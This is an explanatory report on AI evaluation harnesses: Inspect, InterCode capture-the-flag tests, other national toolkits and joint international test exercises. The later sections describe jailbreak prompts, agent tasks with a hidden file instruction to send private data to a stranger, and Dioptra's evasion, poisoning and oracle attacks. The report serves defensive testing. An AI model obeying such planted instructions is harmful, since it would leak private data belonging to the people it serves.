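# Should governments or AI developers build the evaluation harnesses used to judge AI?

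## What an evaluation harness is and who builds one

An evaluation harness is the apparatus for testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It consists of the software that runs the test, the tasks, the isolated computers the model works on, the rules for marking its answers, and the records. Developers consider the results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Public bodies, AI companies, commercial testing firms and nonprofits all build harnesses, or pieces of them. People in AI policy disagree about which of these groups should do so, and the right choice may well differ from one piece to the next.

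The word "harness" comes from software engineering, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that engineers use to run a program under controlled conditions and observe it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces how machine-learning researchers adopted the term for suites that connect a model to standard tasks and measure how well it does. Such a suite can be small for a chatbot answering multiple-choice questions. A model working as an agent, using tools over many steps to complete a task, needs a larger one because someone has to supply the tools and a safe place to use them.

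### One task, from start to finish

Capture-the-flag exercises come from computer security training. Someone hides a short string of text, the flag, on a machine, and the player proves success by producing it. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* documents a test made of 78 such challenges. The test runs on Inspect, an open test framework that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, created. A framework is the reusable software of a harness, into which testers can plug different tasks and models.

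The run begins when the harness loads a task, which consists of a test problem and a way to tell success from failure. In one of the 78 tasks, the model can read a file named unpackme.flag.py and must find the flag hidden in it. The harness also loads the correct flag but doesn't show it to the model.

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The scaffold is the surrounding software that lets it act by providing tools, memory and repeated turns. For a shortened version of this test, AISI's *Tutorial* builds a scaffold from a brief instruction, two tools (a Linux command line and a Python interpreter) and a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats. The model gets three attempts at the flag. The run is limited to 30 messages, compared with the 50 at which the harness stops the full version.

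The model's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can act without reaching outside systems. Here the sandbox is a Docker container, an isolated Linux system on a larger machine. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that the main evaluation program handles each tool call, while the shell command or Python code that the call requires runs inside the container. Whoever designs the sandbox also decides what it contains. This one has a debugger, a network traffic recorder and several cryptography libraries. It has no internet access, so the builders dropped 22 of the original 100 challenges.

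When the model submits an answer, the scorer marks it. A scorer can be code, a person or another model. The flag test needs only one line of code, which checks whether the answer contains the flag. Other questions have many acceptable answers. AISI's tutorial includes a set of questions on good security practice, such as how to store passwords. For these, a judge model (an AI model used as a scorer) decides whether a response matches the reference answer. Inspect uses the model under test as the judge unless the tester names a different one.

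Last, the harness saves a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the test environment's database contains a reservation.

A model's score is the share of the 78 challenges it solves. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 89.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no score because many of its runs were still going after 40 minutes. Years earlier, Google DeepMind had used the same pool of challenges on its own models and reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini Ultra 1.0. Better models probably explain most of that difference, but Google DeepMind's test gave the model only a command line and used a somewhat different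 selection of challenges.

Small changes by the maintainers can also affect a score. In April 2026 they replaced the test's default scaffold to fix a fault that could trap a model in a loop. With the new scaffold, the message a model gets when it stops without calling a tool includes one extra sentence reminding it to submit an answer. The maintainers warn that this may encourage models to submit earlier.

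A model's output varies from run to run, so testers often run each task several times and must choose how to combine the results. Two accurate scores for the same agent can therefore differ widely. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. Its chance of passing at least one of the three is about 98%.

Choices like these also affect elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance on a test through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look weak. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this danger for outside testers.

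### Two meanings of "harness"

Many engineers now say "harness" when they mean the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began when one of its writers complained after a machine-learning conference that he had heard many explanations of the two words and they did not agree. In the broad usage, a harness is everything in an agent except the model. In a narrower usage, the harness is the loop that calls the model and runs its tools, and the scaffold is the instructions and tool descriptions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

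*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, draws a clearer distinction between an agent harness, which wraps a model so that it can act, and an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to run it against tasks. Calling the agent harness a "scaffold" and keeping "harness" for the whole test apparatus removes most of the confusion.

Different organizations can build the harness and the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) introduces a harness that accepts any agent with a minimal programming interface and runs it on a range of benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Inspect users can likewise replace the flag test's simple loop with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. A company's scaffold then runs inside a government's framework, and the score measures the model and the scaffold together.

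*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs 14 models under identical code rather than inside commercial products, because those products handle tools and retries differently and change between releases, after which nobody can reproduce the old score. Identical treatment is fair in one sense, but it can still understate what some models can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do. How strictly to standardize tests depends on whether the tester wants to rank models or find out the most that one of them can do.

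### What lies beneath a score

The tutorial's code for the flag test fits on one screen. The machinery under it does not. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to that machinery in five layers:

- Evaluate is the test framework itself, which should make results reproducible and comparable across model providers.
- Isolate covers the sandboxes, with containment to match the risk of the work.
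- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control the cost.
- Run is the platform a researcher works from, including the machine, the data and the computing power.
- Scale provides supercomputer-level capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download.

AISI says that much of this work is invisible and rarely documented, and that every team attempting serious evaluation builds it from scratch. A university group could write excellent tasks and still have nowhere safe to run them, or no way to host a large model. Public debate tends to focus on the top layer, and mostly on the test questions. Much of the work goes into the lower layers, and it may matter less who builds those, provided that they work and others can inspect them.

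### Four jobs

"Who should evaluate AI?" combines four separate jobs: building the framework, writing the tasks, running the tests and acting on the results. The flag test shows how widely these jobs can be split among different groups. Its challenges come from picoCTF, a hacking competition for students. Researchers on the InterCode project turned 100 of them into a benchmark, Google DeepMind adapted the benchmark for its own models, and AISI supplied the framework that the current version runs on. Anyone with access to a model can run the test.

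AISI separates the first two jobs in its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which requires people who submit tasks to the institute to build them in Inspect. The state therefore provides the framework, and others can write the tasks. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported on a programme in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies test content, namely exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Such data can serve as a held-out test, which testers keep from developers to avoid contamination. Contamination is a model's exposure to questions or answers before the test, which inflates its score.

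Writing a test and running it are harder to separate. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that the boundary between developing and conducting evaluations sometimes blurs. For example, a tester who raises the flag test's message limit from 50 to 75 with one command-line option is running the test and, in a small way, rewriting it.

Acting on evaluation results requires authority more than engineering skill. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, stressed that AISI is not a regulator and that developers still decide whether to release their systems. So even testing a model before its public release gave the British state information but no power to block the release. The United States has involved agencies with more power. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*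 (2026) has a section on the secure deployment of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It sets a 60-day deadline for the Treasury and for the departments that oversee the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

### The builders and their names

State institutes, the government bodies that evaluate AI models, build some harnesses. The clearest example is AISI, which built Inspect. AI developers build them too. Anthropic's engineers first improved Claude Code using feedback from staff and users, then wrote tests for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and later for broader ones such as over-engineering. Tests like these help a company improve a product, which is a different purpose from warning the public about it.

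Commercial testers and nonprofits are third-party evaluators, meaning they are neither the model's developer nor a government. Dreadnode, an AI security company, publishes a format for tasks like the flag test. In its demonstration task, the agent must fetch a flag from a small web server and write it to a file. The package includes a worked solution that agents never see. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, has built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to Inspect.

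METR's case shows that a harness can have both a public and a private builder. The builder and the funder can also differ. Thurnherr and colleagues distinguish tests developed by a government itself, by a government with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies directly.

The state institutes have changed their names, which makes older documents confusing. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) dates its renaming as the AI Security Institute to 14 February 2025. It is often called UK AISI to distinguish it from its foreign counterparts. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described this as the same core mission under a new name.

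A second American change followed President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign to a presidential action of September 2026. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessments of foreign systems. The international network that wrote the guidance on elicitation, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has also dropped "safety" from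 its title. Its ten members are nine countries and the European Union.

The question for each part of a harness is whether a different builder would have produced a different result, and whether the difference would come from knowledge, access to the model, money or interest. A scorer that looks for one exact flag gives the same mark whoever wrote it, but the choice of tasks depends more on the builder. Google DeepMind and the maintainers of Inspect Evals started from the same 100 challenges, and both meant to exclude those that need the internet. According to the maintainers' comparison, Google DeepMind also excluded seven that do not need it and kept three that do.

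## Inspect, the British government's open test framework

Inspect, the framework on which the flag test is built, began as AISI's own software. Anyone has been able to download it since May 2024, and outside testers and at least one other government now run evaluations on it. Its history bears on whether it matters who owns a framework when everyone can read the code, which is a narrow part of the question of who should build harnesses.

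### How an Inspect test works

An Inspect test brings together a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions, each with its right answer or some guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer out of the model, and the scorer marks it. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has longer examples, but a working test can be as short as this one, which leaves out only the lines that load the library:

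```python
@task
def metals():
    return Task(
        dataset=[
            Sample(input="Which metal has the symbol W?", target="tungsten"),
            Sample(input="Which metal has the symbol Sn?", target="tin"),
        ],
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=includes(),
    )
```

The first line registers the test so that a user can start it by name. Each `Sample` pairs a question with its target answer. The simplest available solver, `generate()`, sends the question to the model once and keeps the reply. The scorer, `includes()`, checks whether the target appears anywhere in that reply. This is quick and takes little compute, but it can misgrade answers here. "Platinum" would pass as an answer to the second question because it contains the letters "tin", while "wolfram" would fail as an answer to the first, although it is another name for tungsten. A tester could replace the scorer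 line with a judge model without changing anything else.

A tester can put the same questions to a competitor's model by changing the model name in the command that starts the run. Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers, and to open-weight models on the tester's own computers. The maintainers have to repair these connections regularly because the companies keep changing their interfaces. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records fixes in October for failures that followed an interface change at Perplexity and a new version of Anthropic's software package. That month the maintainers also added support for new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

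Bigger tests have the same structure. Inspect treats an agent as a kind of solver, so in the flag test the loop of reasoning and tool calls replaced `generate()`. Testers can give the agent ready-made tools, such as a command line, a text editor or web search, or write new ones in Python. They can also write their own rules for solvers. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's examples, the model may reply NEED_HINT instead of answering, and the solver then supplies a hint. Scorers can be customised too. For mathematics problems, another example uses a model to check whether two expressions, such as 2x+3 and 3+2x, are equivalent.

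For tests in which the model runs code, the tester also chooses a sandbox. Docker is enough for a small test on one machine. Inspect also supports virtual machines, commercial cloud sandboxes, and Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The tester can cap the number of messages, the running time, the cost, or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

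Finally, Inspect writes a log, which the tester can open in a viewer to read individual transcripts. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) cites as a practical advantage that the tester can send these logs to anyone to read, including people with no account on the tester's servers.

### Why AISI built it and gave it away

JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and led its development at AISI, told the institute that he wanted governments, researchers and AI labs to share a technical foundation for testing frontier models together. He has since founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect with AISI.

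The institute released Inspect under an open-source license on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first such platform released by a state-backed body and named the intended users as start-ups, academics, AI developers and foreign governments. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, argued that testers need a shared approach to collaborate well. He also described the release as a way of giving back to open-source AI developers, some of whom had published their training data and evaluation code. He hoped that outsiders would adapt the platform as well as use it.

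OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI had each published an open framework before Inspect came out, and many people could rerun a standard question-and-answer benchmark before 2024. Rerunning less common tests was harder. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding page for the collection of ready-made tests that accompanies Inspect, describes the alternative as working with unmaintained research code from individual projects. Each project had its own way of calling a model and recording the answer. With a shared framework, an outsider can rerun a published test on a different model or change one part of it, for instance to study whether models notice they are being tested.

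The release did not include everything AISI used. In August 2024, METR noted that the institute had internal tools for running many copies of Inspect at once, and an unpublished library that let Inspect use METR's tasks. An outsider could repeat a test but would have struggled to do so at AISI's scale. The Engineering Playbook of June 2026 narrowed that gap, although AISI says it opens parts of its research stack and links to code where that code is public.

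### Who uses Inspect, and for what

Apollo Research, an organization that tests advanced AI agents, gives the most detailed account of switching to Inspect. It had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own lightweight framework. On 13 November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would retire that framework and build all new tests in Inspect.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* discusses the arguments against switching. Apollo would lose control over the framework's design. Its own framework prioritized type safety, which means catching mismatched kinds of data before they cause errors, and Inspect did not. A general tool would also be more complex than a narrow one. New features would arrive more slowly because Apollo would have to persuade others to add them, and moving the existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs.

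Apollo thought it wasteful for every testing group to solve the same problems separately, such as running tasks at scale and building secure sandboxes. It had also found converting its tests into whatever framework a partner used "quite painful". If everyone adopted Inspect, they could exchange tests and compare methods more easily. Apollo also wanted to support open tools on principle.

The trial turned up various problems, but Apollo considered none of them fundamental. Inspect already had features that Apollo's own framework lacked, including web browsing tools, and Apollo expected it to gain others that would have taken Apollo months to build. Allaire's team also impressed Apollo. They often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours, and had many features ready the morning after Apollo raised the need. By the end, Apollo trusted the team to look after its requirements and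 to maintain the software for at least a few years. Apollo was judging the maintainers as much as their code, and might well have kept its own framework if a slower team had published the same software.

METR made a similar move from Vivaria, its earlier web application for running agents on tasks and studying how to get better performance from them. According to METR's *Vivaria*, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and is moving its internal work there too. It has also built Hawk, the cloud platform mentioned earlier, around Inspect. According to METR's *Hawk*, a researcher lists the tasks, agents and models in a configuration file. Hawk then sets up the isolated containers, manages model credentials, collects the logs and loads the results into a database.

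Hawk is free to download, but running it takes a fair amount of hardware. METR's *Getting Started* calls for at least 12 virtual processors on Amazon's cloud for one small sandboxed evaluation, even in the reduced starter version. A new Amazon account typically comes with eight. The user can ask for more, but approval may take days, and Amazon often refuses requests from new accounts.

The United States government also runs tests on Inspect. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) identifies it as the framework the center uses for its evaluations. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks covering areas such as cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics, and concluded that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. For the agent tasks, CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent, the same basic loop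 as in the flag test.

AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but does not name them. In the same account, it names Apollo and METR as users but no AI developers. Testers can run Claude Code inside Inspect, but that is little evidence that Anthropic itself uses the framework. AISI has documented the labs' participation less than that of the other groups Allaire hoped to bring together.

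### What the alternatives were built for

EleutherAI's framework began as a way for its maintainers to compare their results with those in the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (Gao, Tow, Abbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 60 standard benchmarks and lists NVIDIA and Cohere, which both develop AI models, among the organizations that use the software internally. This framework has the clearer record of use by developers.

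The *Language Model Evaluation Harness* is especially good at measuring the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, which requires access to more than the model's written output. This works for open-weight models, but the chat interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic return only generated text, so testers cannot run tasks that need these probabilities on their models. The software's overview also describes no sandbox for agents, which makes the harness a poor fit for tests like the flag test.

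OpenAI has used the name Evals for both an open-source package and a hosted product. The package is a framework with a registry of tests for OpenAI's models, and customers can also write private tests based on their own data. Outsiders may submit tests to the registry if they fit one of OpenAI's templates, but OpenAI does not currently accept tests with custom code, which rules out much of what Inspect's solvers and scorers are for. OpenAI staff look at the submitted tests when they consider improvements to future models, and the company reserves the right to use the data to improve its services. These terms are sensible for a company seeking bug reports, but they would not suit a regulator that wanted its questions to stay unfamiliar to the model.

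It is unclear how actively OpenAI maintains the package. In May 2025, the software directory Ecosyste.ms listed the most recent code change as December 2024. A later listing, Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Evals*, dates the last update to 14 April 2026.

OpenAI is closing the hosted product, which let customers manage their tests through its dashboard. OpenAI (2026) recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source tool, and explains how to recreate a test there by hand. Some scores may not match after the move, and OpenAI advises customers to recheck any judge model before relying on it. The schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave customers just under five months from the announcement before their existing tests became read-only.

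Vivaria ran the whole agent inside the task's container, whereas Inspect runs only the agent's commands there. Vivaria ran on a central server, so a team could watch the same run and mark interesting moments. A researcher could also return to an earlier point in a run, change the agent's settings and continue from there, which is very useful for elicitation. In 2024 METR listed this ability to go back among the features that Inspect lacked. Inspect's advantages were its shareable logs and its support for simple benchmarks without tools, which METR had never designed Vivaria to run. METR was already considering turning Vivaria into a tool for managing many copies of Inspect, a job that Hawk now does.

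Harbor is the newest of these frameworks and the closest to a rival to Inspect for agent testing. Its creators had already made Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) reports that virtually every frontier lab had used the first version. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, some users had also used Terminal-Bench in ways its creators did not expect, to tune prompts and to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Harbor openly supports these uses. It can run thousands of containers in parallel, and the results can serve as test scores or as training material.

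Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as a folder containing an instruction, an environment and a test script that writes a number as the reward. This format suits agents well but is cumbersome for plain factual questions, which also need an environment and a script. *Harbor-Index*, by Terminal-Bench's creators, drew on 54 existing benchmarks that people had adapted to the format. Other frameworks can run Harbor tasks, including Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute lists FeatureBench, a set of 200 software-development tasks, among the tests available in Inspect through a connecting package. Shaw (2026), in *Harbor*, calls Harbor the official harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, so anyone who wants a comparable score has a reason to use it.

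| Framework | Builder | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | Eleven releases from 6 to 31 October 2026 (UK AI Security Institute) |
| Harbor | Creators of Terminal-Bench | Version 0.27.0 on 21 November 2026 (Shaw) |
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI | Version 0.4.13 on 31 August 2026 (Gao and colleagues) |
| Vivaria | METR | Still works, but METR is winding down new features (METR) |
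| Evals, open-source package | OpenAI | Last listed update 14 April 2026 (Enterprise DNA) |
| Evals, hosted product | OpenAI | Read-only from 31 October 2026, with shutdown due on 30 November (OpenAI) |

### Does open code make the owner unimportant?

It may not matter that a government body owns Inspect, since anyone can read, copy and change it. This argument has considerable merit, because open code protects users when an owner loses interest. People who built tests on Vivaria can keep running them as long as they are willing to maintain the software, whereas customers of OpenAI's hosted product have to rebuild theirs elsewhere.

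Openness also gives outsiders some influence. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main package. Volunteers wrote an extension that sends Inspect's results to Weights & Biases, a commercial service for tracking experiments, and *Extending Inspect Framework Integrating Weights and Biases* reports that AISI now uses the extension in its own workflow. NIST also describes working with the developers of a companion tool for reading transcripts so that its features would fit CAISI's needs.

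Inspect's maintainers still have to decide what the software does by default, and these defaults can change scores. On 9 October 2026 they changed how the framework arranges text and images in some prompts, and warned that affected tests might produce different baseline results on a rerun. Three days earlier they had fixed a fault in two of the standard scorers, which gave full marks whenever the correct answer was blank after Inspect had tidied the text. On 14 October they made the Docker sandbox stricter, so that by default a test can no longer give its container write access to folders on the host computer. The UK AI Security Institute's public changelog lists all these changes, but a user would have to read it closely to know which old results to distrust.

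CAISI's test of DeepSeek shows how one of Inspect's defaults can affect a published result. The model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and token budget. It used the same scaffold and budget rules for every model, but the absolute scores still depend on a general-purpose agent that Inspect's maintainers designed. Like any user, CAISI could have substituted another agent, but it would then have had to justify that choice instead.

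A user who dislikes the maintainers' decisions can copy the code and run a separate version, but maintaining it takes a lot of work. The user has to connect it to each new model, repair it when a provider changes its interface, and find the security faults. Inspect's eleven releases in less than four weeks give some idea of the workload. Apollo had a working framework entirely under its own control and decided that keeping it was not worth the effort. A small university group is much less able to maintain its own version.

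A company or a nonprofit would probably have made the same October fixes as AISI. The fixes look like ordinary repairs, and none of them favors one developer over another. An owner's interests are easier to see in what its framework makes convenient. AISI needed to test agents on dangerous tasks, and Inspect has many kinds of sandbox. Harbor's creators heard from people who wanted to improve agents, so they combined testing and training in one system. OpenAI collects outside tests partly to help it develop its next models.

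Nonprofit ownership of a framework does not stop model developers from setting the conditions of a test either. When people disagree about how to word a benchmark's prompts, Gao and colleagues first use any procedure that model developers have agreed on, then any clear official version, and only then what evaluators agree on. They do this because readers compare scores from different papers even when told not to.

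The most useful safeguard for Inspect may be the routine step of reporting the framework version, agent and token budget used for each score. Anyone comparing a score from September 2026 with one from November should have these details. Because the code is open, a reader with these details can install the old version and check the result.

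## Test toolkits built by other national institutes

Inspect is one of several government-backed test toolkits. Singapore, Japan and the United States have each published others. The Singaporean and Japanese toolkits help ordinary companies check the products they build on top of AI models, rather than probe the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

Passing one kind of test is weak evidence of passing the other. A bank's chatbot may stay polite and guard every customer's data even though the model inside it could help a hacker who reached it by another route. A model too weak to hack anything can still reveal a customer's account number.

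### Singapore and Japan: checking products

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, set up the not-for-profit AI Verify Foundation, which is behind two linked tools. The older one, AI Verify, is a scheme for assessing how responsibly a company uses AI. The foundation has added a web application, Process Checks, which companies can use to work through 11 internationally recognised governance principles for a product that uses a language model.

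The second tool, Project Moonshot, tests the product itself. A company can run ready-made sets of prompts through its application, or use Moonshot for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. OECD's *Project Moonshot* lists the intended users as developers, compliance teams and owners of AI systems, who can run tests before and after launch. The best-documented user is Singapore's own AI safety institute, which has used it to run two large international tests.

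Moonshot has moved from a trial release to a general release meant to fit into a company's existing systems. A February 2026 listing gives the AI Verify Foundation's main package as version 0.7.6. Good First Issue's *aiverify-foundation/moonshot*, a snapshot from mid-December 2025, dates the latest code change to 11 December. The foundation was therefore still maintaining the software a year ago, but this is weak evidence of the software's condition today.

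Japan's AI Safety Institute released its AI Safety Evaluation Environment as free, open-source software in September 2025. The tool is meant for companies that build or operate AI systems, and it follows two guides the institute issued in 2024, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming (Japan AISI, 2026). The evaluation guide lists ten perspectives, including toxic output, fairness, privacy, robustness and data quality, and describes a desired state for each. A tester can check robustness by sending garbled or hostile input, but data quality is harder to test from outside because it includes keeping proper records of the training data.

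In October 2025 the institute formed a task force to improve the tool, with members including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft. No company leads it. Mitsubishi Research Institute, a private firm, acts as secretariat and facilitates the discussions, a role separate from writing the code. The companies tried the tool and, according to Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026), found too few ready-made datasets for different uses and wanted help making their own. They also wanted tests of AI agents, attacks spread over several messages, and a way to compare several judge models.

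Better software would solve only some of the companies' problems. They had no clear pass marks, so staff often lacked the confidence to decide whether a product was safe enough, and they found the return on safety spending hard to calculate. The institute's interviews with four outside experts suggested that testing could still be worthwhile because the results could serve as evidence that a company had exercised reasonable care. Japan AISI also warns against "safe but inconvenient AI" that drives users away. That concern is sensible for a customer-service product but much less relevant to testing whether a model can help somebody make a weapon.

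The task force published its findings in April 2026 and left detailed decisions about new functions to the following fiscal year. It still planned to draw up a roadmap with the institute.

### Dioptra and NIST's other tests

NIST started open development of its Dioptra platform in 2022. According to a NIST spokesperson cited in SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, it was in an early test version until 26 July 2024. Dioptra came out of research on three kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. Evasion attacks alter an input so that the model produces a wrong output. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data, and oracle attacks use repeated queries to extract information about the model or its data. All three can be used against image classifiers as well as chatbots.

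A Dioptra user sets up a test by combining modules in a short configuration file, then starts it from a web page or a Python program. Dioptra saves a snapshot of everything the test used so that others can repeat it. The intended users include developers testing their own models, organisations deciding whether to buy a model, and auditors. NIST's *Dioptra* gives the current version as 1.1.0, without a date.

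NIST employees wrote part of Dioptra, and contractors wrote the rest and licensed or assigned their copyright to NIST. NIST can therefore legally keep distributing the software if a contractor leaves, although it would still need people who understand the code.

CAISI was part of NIST, yet it tested frontier models with Britain's Inspect. Inspect may suit agents better than Dioptra, which NIST designed for a wider range of AI. Either way, the choice shows that owning a toolkit for one kind of test is little evidence of whether a government can do the other kind. Defense One (2026) reported that the first tests in NIST's separate exclusive-data programme were due to start in August 2026.

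The tests that CAISI and UK AISI run together are very different from a product check. In July 2026, they examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with no connection to Singapore's toolkit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out when the company was about to let anyone download the model. Once the model was available to download, outsiders could run it without the company's supervision, whatever safeguards the company's own products had.

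### European and South Korean work

The European Union has also shown interest in Inspect. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), an article on an EU website, suggested that open tools like this could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office has since taken part in hacking tests that used Inspect.

The EU also sets conditions for tests that others build. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, which means roughly that a result is sound within the test and holds outside the laboratory. A developer, a nonprofit or a government could build a harness that meets those conditions.

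South Korea's AI Safety Institute has worked with Singapore's to test AI agents for data leaks. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that the agents risked exposing sensitive data during routine, multi-step workplace tasks, even though nobody was attacking them. A company could reasonably worry about this product risk without caring whether the same model can write malicious code.

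### Three joint tests

All these institutes belong to the international network, which has run three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later exercise and had found none by October 2026.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three benchmarks, one in 14 languages |
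| Harmful requests, February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts, in ten languages with the English originals |
| Data leaks and fraud by agents, July 2025 | Singapore | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Hacking by agents, July 2025 | Britain | Two open-weight models, unnamed | 119 capture-the-flag tasks |

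The pilot was a proof of concept for the network's first meeting. The American institute ran the 14-language benchmark, on which Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

In the second exercise, native speakers checked the translated prompts, and Singapore ran them on both models using Moonshot. A judge model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the participating institutes then marked the answers in their own languages, and their marks took precedence over the judge model's. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

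Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. They do not reveal which was which. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy, English trailed the best of the other languages by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

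The judge model's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Most often, this happened when the model under test gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge model treated the warning as sufficient. A separate part of the exercise, on hacking, involved more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

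For the third exercise, the institutes tested agents on fraud and data leaks with simulated tools, which imitated actions such as sending an email without performing them. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the larger, closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open one about 23%. These rates are well below those for the chat test, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

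The pass rates are also hard to interpret as measures of safety. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, using a tool incorrectly. Incompetence could also raise a score. Canada's institute found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The institute expects the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves. The Farsi result might therefore be good enough for a company choosing a product today, but not for predicting the risk from next year's model.

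Two judge models marked the agents' work. One disagreed with human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The second judge's developer says the model supports only English.

UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tasks. Of the 119 tasks, 79 came from InterCode, the benchmark behind the flag test, and 40 from the harder Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes.

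The testers also found faults in the test setup. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One InterCode task told the agent to use encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. The published report is also inconsistent about which model got worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output. It is Model E in the statistical analysis but Model F in the list of key findings. Seah and colleagues were mainly studying test methods, and these errors may be more useful to other testers than the scores.

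### What the network agreed in July 2026

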